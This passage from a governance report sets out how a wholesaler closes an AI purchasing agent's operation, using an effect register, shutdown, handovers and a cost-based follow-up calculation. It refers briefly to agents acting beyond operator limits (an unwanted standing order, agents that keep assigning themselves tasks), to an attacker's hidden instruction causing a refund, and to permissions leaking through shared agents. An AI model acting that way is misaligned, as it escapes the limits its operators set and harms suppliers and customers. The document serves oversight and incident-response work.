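An organisation closes an operation by recording a decision that it needs no more active follow-up. Whichever governance units it chooses, the wholesaler can reasonably close the purchasing agent's afternoon of work once it has stopped anything still running, assigned every known residual effect to someone, and searched for unknown effects until further searching would cost more than the harm it is likely to prevent. The wholesaler still answers for anything the search missed.

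To close an operation, an organisation declares the expected effects before the agent starts, then builds an effect register, stops live work, decides what to do about each remaining effect, sets a follow-up period, and records the closure along with the events that would reopen the operation. Official guidance supports some of these steps, and the rest are this report's inference.

### What official guidance supports

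In October 2026, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), National Security Agency (NSA) and Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) published the most relevant guidance, *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training*. It contains ten voluntary practices for handling incidents with AI agents. "Super intelligence" is the Trump administration's term for AI, as MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map* explains. The guidance is mainly for organisations that train or test highly capable agents on long tasks with little supervision, but the agencies say the practices may also apply to deployers.

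The practices deal with "control incidents", in which an agent takes significant actions without instruction and compromises limits set by its operator. A wrong digit in record 4471 would not count, because the agent was doing what the manager asked. Nor would the revenue department's refund, because the agencies treat an attacker's hidden instruction as an instruction. The unwanted standing order might count, since their examples include unauthorised financial transactions and their definition covers implicit limits. Whether something is a control incident therefore depends on why the agent acted. An unpaid supplier is in the same position whatever the reason, so a closure procedure has to start from the effect.

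NIST may fill part of this gap. MeriTalk reports that the agency is considering a new part of its main incident-response guide for harm from misuse, malfunction or unintended actions, presumably including harm from a wrong account number. NIST's bulletin of 2 November, *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026), lists clarifying the responsibilities of developers, deployers and users as future work. NIST's AI Risk Management Framework of 2023 already calls for organisations to document residual risks to those who acquire an AI system and to its end users, but the wholesaler's suppliers belong to neither group.

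Singapore's framework for agentic AI covers ordinary business use. It recommends that organisations assess and limit risks beforehand, make people meaningfully accountable, put technical controls in place, and help users act responsibly. The May update added case studies and advice on multi-agent systems and third-party agents, according to the law firm Baker McKenzie (2026). The framework is voluntary, but organisations remain legally accountable for their agents' actions, according to Conventus Law's *Singapore Introduces New Model AI Governance Framework For Agentic AI*. The framework treats whether an agent's actions can be reversed as a factor in risk, and recommends human approval before irreversible ones.

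CISA (2026) also addressed reversibility in joint guidance released on 1 May with the NSA and agencies in Australia, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom. The AI company TinyFish quotes the guidance as advising that "resilience, reversibility and risk containment" come ahead of efficiency until security practices and standards mature.

| Step | What official guidance supports | What this report infers |
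|---|---|---|
| Declare expected effects | Assessing risks and setting the agent's limits beforehand | Listing the effects themselves and how long each should last |
| Build an effect register | Keeping logs that let someone reconstruct what the agent did | A list of effects for each operation, with owners |
| Stop live work | Shutting agents down and revoking credentials after an incident | Doing the same after a successful operation |
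| Decide on each effect | Notifying affected parties and recording accepted risk | The four possible decisions, and a limit on accepting other people's losses |
| Set a follow-up period | Monitoring agents that are still in use | The length of the period and the rule for ending it |
| Record closure | Documenting the decision to resume after an incident | A closure record for each operation, with reopening events |

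### Declare the effects before the agent starts

The purchasing manager can't list the agent's steps in advance, but she can list the results she expects. She might write that 10,000 supplier records will change, about 200 suppliers will each receive one email, one catalogue file will go online for 40 partners to download, and nothing else outside the company should change. She should also note how long each effect is meant to last and which the company can't undo.

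Comparing this list with the logs afterwards shows any effects that weren't listed and any listed effects that didn't happen. The standing order appears in the logs but not on the list, so somebody has to explain it. If the agent changed only 9,999 records, the comparison also shows that it missed one.

The declaration should also include a provisional follow-up budget and the name of the person who will approve closure. If the manager sets these after the agent has finished, pressure to move on to other work will tempt her to keep the follow-up short. An agent that only answers questions from a database needs a one-line declaration, and a repeated task can reuse an earlier one. The American agencies similarly allow one risk assessment to cover several runs, according to *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script*, a lawyer's summary in National Law Review.

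### Build the effect register

The effect register is a list of the operation's known residual effects, each with an owner and a status. A week after the purchasing agent finished, OP-317's register might contain these entries:

| Effect | Decision | Owner | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong account number in record 4471 | Correct the record and pay the supplier | Accountant | Both done; bank still trying to recover £6,200 from the stranger |
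| Standing order for boxes | Compensate by cancelling it and paying the fee | Purchasing manager | Cancelled; supplier has confirmed |
| Emails with a mistaken delivery date | Compensate by sending a correction | Purchasing manager | 12 sent, 11 replies |
| Wrong price of paper cups in partners' web shops | Hand over to each partner | Sales manager | 38 of 40 partners have accepted |
| Catalogue copies held by strangers | Accept | Sales director | New file and a notice on the download page |
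| Errors in records that nobody has found yet | Follow up | Accountant | About 20 expected at the start, 3 found |

The last entry is an estimate. Without it, the register would look finished once the company had dealt with the errors it knew about.

The wholesaler needs to decide early how its lawyers will use the register. The lawyer who summarised the practices for the National Law Review advises companies to have a lawyer direct incident investigations where appropriate, so that the findings stay confidential in a lawsuit. But the clerk who has to correct a record can't use a register that only lawyers can open. The wholesaler could avoid this by keeping the facts in an ordinary business document and the legal analysis in a separate one. She also notes that the agencies want companies to preserve a lot of evidence, including tool calls the system refused, and suggests reconciling this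 with privacy rules and deletion schedules before an incident happens.

### Stop live work

The wholesaler should stop live work before it settles the rest of the register, because that work will keep producing new effects. Staff can use the shutdown checks described earlier to find it. Before deleting a job or closing an account, staff should save its settings and history, since these may be the only record of who created it and what it did.

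According to ExecutiveGov's *NIST Identifies AI Incident Response and Security Gaps*, participants at a NIST workshop in May warned that isolating a single machine may not prevent further unauthorised activity by an agent, because the agent can reach many tools and connected services. They wanted more attention to containment based on the agent's permissions and to revoking its credentials.

After an incident, the American agencies also want organisations to pause similar agents and check that their shutdown mechanisms work before resuming their use. For the wholesaler, a simple check is to try the agent's old token and confirm that the supplier database refuses it.

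Some live work is meant to continue. If the company wanted to keep the standing order, OP-317 could not close while deliveries were arriving under its authority. The order should instead become a separate operation with its own owner, end date and follow-up, and a credential that permits only that order. The wholesaler answers for the deliveries under either arrangement.

### Correct, compensate, hand over or accept

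The owner of each remaining effect has four options, including correcting it and compensating for it. The owner can correct an effect that the company controls, such as a wrong record, provided the next overnight import does not restore the error. If the company can offset an effect but not reverse it, the owner can compensate for it. One mistake may need both correction and compensation.

Accepting an effect means deciding to take no further action. The American agencies partly support this, since they want an organisation that restarts an agent after an incident to document the residual risk it accepts. But they are concerned with the risk of running the agent again, whereas a residual effect may already be costing somebody money.

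The wholesaler can accept its own losses, such as a £30 cancellation fee that is not worth disputing, but it has no right to accept a loss for a supplier that doesn't know about it. It should first tell the supplier, or do what it reasonably can to reach people it cannot identify. So the notice must go up on the download page before the sales director accepts the strangers' copies. The person who accepts an effect should also record why, because a reason such as "too expensive to fix" may stop being true when a cheaper method appears.

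### What a valid handover needs

A handover is valid if the new owner has received notice, has accepted the duty, and has the power and the evidence to act. Suppose the wholesaler wants a partner to correct the price of paper cups in its web shop. The four conditions apply like this:

| Condition | What satisfies it | What does not |
|---|---|---|
| Notice | A message that reaches the person who sets the partner's prices | An email to a general inbox that nobody has read |
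| Acceptance | A reply confirming that the partner will make the change | Silence |
| Power | The partner can edit its own shop | The shop's prices come from a franchise owner who has not been told |
| Evidence | The wrong price, the correct price, and the dates when the file was online | "Some prices may be incorrect" |

If any condition fails, the effect stays on the wholesaler's register. When two partners don't reply, the sales manager should phone them. If they still don't answer, she can record that she warned them and that they did not accept the handover, and the sales director can decide whether to accept the effect. This is more honest than marking the handover as complete, and the next person to read the register will know that customers may still be seeing the wrong price.

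Official guidance supports notice and evidence. The American agencies want organisations to notify anyone whose systems an agent compromised, even if those systems were not its final target, and to share timelines and transcripts with the people responding. The need for acceptance and power is an inference from cases such as the sale of the packaging business, where the buyer had a duty to manage an order it could not change. Reid and colleagues identify who is in a position to act on each risk they cover, and it is useful to ask the same question before choosing a recipient.

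Parnes (2026), a co-founder of a security company, argues in *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?* that the practices leave victims exposed, citing notices that arrived months late. The criticism is partly unfair, because the agencies want organisations to notify affected parties and to create channels through which outsiders can report problems. But the practices are voluntary and address the organisation running the agent, so a company that hears nothing cannot use them to demand an answer.

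Contracts can give business partners that right. ExecutiveGov reports that participants in NIST's workshop called for stronger terms on incident notices and vendors' responsibilities. The wholesaler's contract with its agent's vendor could require notice within two days, a named contact and access to the relevant logs, so that the wholesaler can act when the vendor hands it a problem.

### What practitioners say about ownership

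To keep a register with named owners, a company has to know which agents it has. Elsayed and Jones (2026), in *Agentic Explainability at Scale*, interviewed ten AI governance practitioners and domain experts in large companies that were expanding their use of agents, and surveyed 370 executives involved in governing AI. Almost all the practitioners wanted to start with an inventory of agents that recorded who owned each one, where it ran and whether it was active. One said, "You have to start with a catalog, because the rest is very complex". Some companies had thousands of agents, many built by employees without technical training.

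The practitioners worried about agents that kept giving themselves tasks when nobody was clearly responsible for switching them off, and about agents whose permission to change data could lead to irreversible harm. Elsayed and Jones note that regulators want the deployer to be responsible, but the practitioners said that deployers can find it hard to keep a person overseeing every agent and its decisions. An organisation therefore has reason to name one person for each effect, because a general statement that the company is responsible doesn't assign anyone to act.

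Whoever closes an operation should also check who can still use the agent. In one healthcare example, an employee who may read patient records builds an agent that works with her permissions, then shares it with a colleague who has no such access. The colleague can now get the records through the agent. Revoking tokens issued to the agent might not stop this if it works through the employee's account.

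In the survey, 80.2% of executives rated automatic safeguards that block agents from breaking policy as critical or highly critical, and 76.1% said the same of audit trails. The 40% figure for human oversight of high-impact decisions counts only those who chose "highly critical", so it does not show that oversight matters less to them. Elsayed and Jones work for Credo AI, which sells AI governance software, and they thank the company's experts for insights that shaped the findings. The survey measured what people in this field want, not what their companies do, and the reported findings don't cover how long anyone should follow up an agent's work.

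### How long to keep looking

The wholesaler can estimate a sensible follow-up period if errors come to light at a fairly steady rate. In an invented example, 20 of the 10,000 records (0.2%) contain an error, such as a wrong address, payment date or account number. Half of the remaining errors surface every four weeks, perhaps because a payment bounces or a supplier complains. Having an accountant watch for errors costs £200 a week and saves £500 for each one that surfaces, because the accountant can act before the damage grows.

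The number of errors expected to remain after t weeks is:

R(t) = 20 × (½)^(t/4)

The share that surfaces in any one week is 1 − (½)^(1/4), or about 15.9%. One more week is therefore expected to save £500 × 0.159 × R(t), and the wholesaler should continue as long as this exceeds £200.

| Weeks completed | Errors expected to remain | Expected saving from the next week |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20 | £1,591 |
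| 4 | 10 | £796 |
| 8 | 5 | £398 |
| 12 | 2.5 | £199 |

After 12 weeks, another week would save slightly less than it costs, so the accountant stops. By then the company has spent £2,400 and saved £8,750, a net gain of £6,350. If she continued for a full year, she would find nearly all the errors and save about £10,000, but the company would spend £10,400.

The 2.5 remaining errors are an average. If there were exactly 20 errors at the start, there is about a 93% chance that at least one is left. The wholesaler is therefore closing the operation knowing that it has probably missed something, and it still answers for what it missed. If one of these errors leaves a supplier unpaid in week 20, the wholesaler owes the supplier that money and cannot use the calculation as a defence. The calculation only helps the wholesaler decide when to stop paying someone to watch for errors.

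The result depends heavily on the assumptions:

| Time for half the errors to surface | Weekly cost | Stop after | Errors expected to remain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 weeks | £200 | 12 weeks | 2.5 |
| 4 weeks | £100 | 16 weeks | 1.25 |
| 4 weeks | £400 | 8 weeks | 5 |
| 2 weeks | £200 | 8 weeks | 1.25 |
| 8 weeks | £200 | 17 weeks | 4.6 |
| 26 weeks | £200 | 11 weeks | 14.9 |
| 52 weeks | £200 | Do not start | 20 |

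Doubling the weekly cost shortens the follow-up by exactly one half-life, here four weeks, and halving the cost lengthens it by the same amount. A longer half-life at first justifies a longer follow-up, but if errors appear very slowly, each week of watching finds so few that under the rule it is best to stop early or not start.

Slow errors still matter, but they need a cheaper method than weekly watching. With a half-life of 52 weeks, about three errors surface in the first quarter. If the accountant spent one week at the end of the quarter looking for them, and finding them late saved only £100 each, she would save about £318 at a cost of £200.

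### Where the calculation misleads

The £500 is only the wholesaler's saving. Suppose each error also costs the supplier £1,500 in overdraft fees and staff time that early correction would prevent. Finding one then saves £2,000 in total, and follow-up is worthwhile for 20 weeks, after which about 0.6 errors remain. The extra eight weeks cost the wholesaler £1,600 and save it about £940, while suppliers save about £2,810. A company that looks only at its own accounts will stop at 12 weeks, even though continuing would save its suppliers more than it would cost the company.

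The total is the better figure to use, for the same reason that a company should pay for its agent's mistakes. The wholesaler may not know what its suppliers lose, but it can ask the first few whose errors it finds. For harms with no sensible price, such as a leaked medical history, the gene-therapy approach described earlier is a better guide than the calculation.

The rule is also hard to apply to rare catastrophes. Suppose that each week there is a one in 10,000 chance that further searching will prevent a £5 million loss, perhaps by finding a password to the payment system in the published catalogue. That chance is worth £500 a week on average, more than twice the cost of searching. If the chance never fell, the accountant would have to search for ever under the rule. If it were one in ten million instead, it would be worth 50p a week and she would stop after 12 weeks, as before. The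 wholesaler cannot know which figure is right, and an average is a poor guide for a company that one such loss would bankrupt.

Handling possible catastrophes separately is more sensible. Before closing an operation, the organisation should search every published file and sent email for passwords, personal data and confidential prices, whatever the result of the calculation. Software can do this in a few minutes. The American agencies likewise want organisations to set severity scores in advance, and accept that the right response may depend on those scores. The weekly calculation can then deal with the many small errors, for which averages work.

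The starting estimate may also be wrong. If an accountant checks 500 random records and finds no errors, the true rate could still be 0.2%, because a sample of that size would miss every error about 37% of the time. Even 60 errors in the full 10,000 records would be consistent with a clean sample. The errors she finds during the follow-up are a better guide. If the estimate is right, she should find about ten in the first four weeks, five in the next four and two or three in the four after that. If she finds ten, nine and eleven, the errors aren't declining and she should continue the follow-up.

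Some errors never surface. A supplier that the wholesaler pays twice may keep quiet, and a record with the wrong contact name may go unused for years. Another random check at the end of the follow-up, concentrating on records that nobody has used since the agent changed them, would give some idea of how many such errors remain.

The rule also compares only two choices, watching for another week or stopping. Checking all 10,000 records would take 167 hours and cost about £3,330 at £20 an hour. A reviewer who caught 80% of the errors would save £8,000, a net gain of about £4,670, which is less than the gain from 12 weeks of watching. Catching all 20 errors would bring a net gain of about £6,670, slightly more than watching. A targeted check, such as the one-hour review of changed bank accounts suggested earlier, is likely to be the best value.

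### Record the closure and what reopens it

The final audit record that Sharma and Shah propose is made when an agent terminates. The closure record comes later, in this case after 12 weeks, and covers the effects of the agent's actions. It should state who closed the operation and when, what the follow-up found, how many errors probably remain, which effects the company accepted and why, and who will deal with late reports. It should also state where the logs are kept and when the company may delete them.

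The purchasing manager should not approve the closure alone, since she asked for the work and wants it finished. The finance director could review and approve it in ten minutes using the register. A company that runs thousands of operations a day cannot review each one this way, but software can close the simplest ones if the logs match the declaration, no live work remains, and every effect is within the company's own systems and easy to reverse. People can review a sample of these closures, along with every operation that produced an undeclared effect.

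Closing an operation and letting the agent run again are separate decisions. The wholesaler may need next quarter's update before the 12 weeks are over. The American agencies recommend replaying an incident to check whether stronger controls would have caught it. The wholesaler could rerun the edit of record 4471 in a test copy of its database and check whether the revised rule 12 now holds it for a second approval.

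An organisation should reopen a closed operation if an outside report traces back to it, if someone finds live work that the shutdown missed, makes a legal claim or asks to correct personal data, or if there is evidence of a fault in a similar operation that the closed one may share. The last condition follows from the agencies' advice to investigate similar agents after an incident. For example, if next quarter's run misreads one supplier's letters, the accountant should check how OP-317 handled them.

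People outside the organisation can only report problems if they know whom to contact. A telephone number in every email the agent sends and on the catalogue's download page costs almost nothing, and people can still use it after the accountant has stopped monitoring.

An organisation can reopen an operation to correct one error without repeating the whole search. Suppose a supplier phones in week 30 about a wrong delivery address. The accountant corrects the record, puts right any loss, and adds a line to the register. The closure record predicted two or three late errors, so this one is no reason to resume the search. Six late errors would be a reason, because if the estimate were right, six or more would turn up less than 5% of the time.
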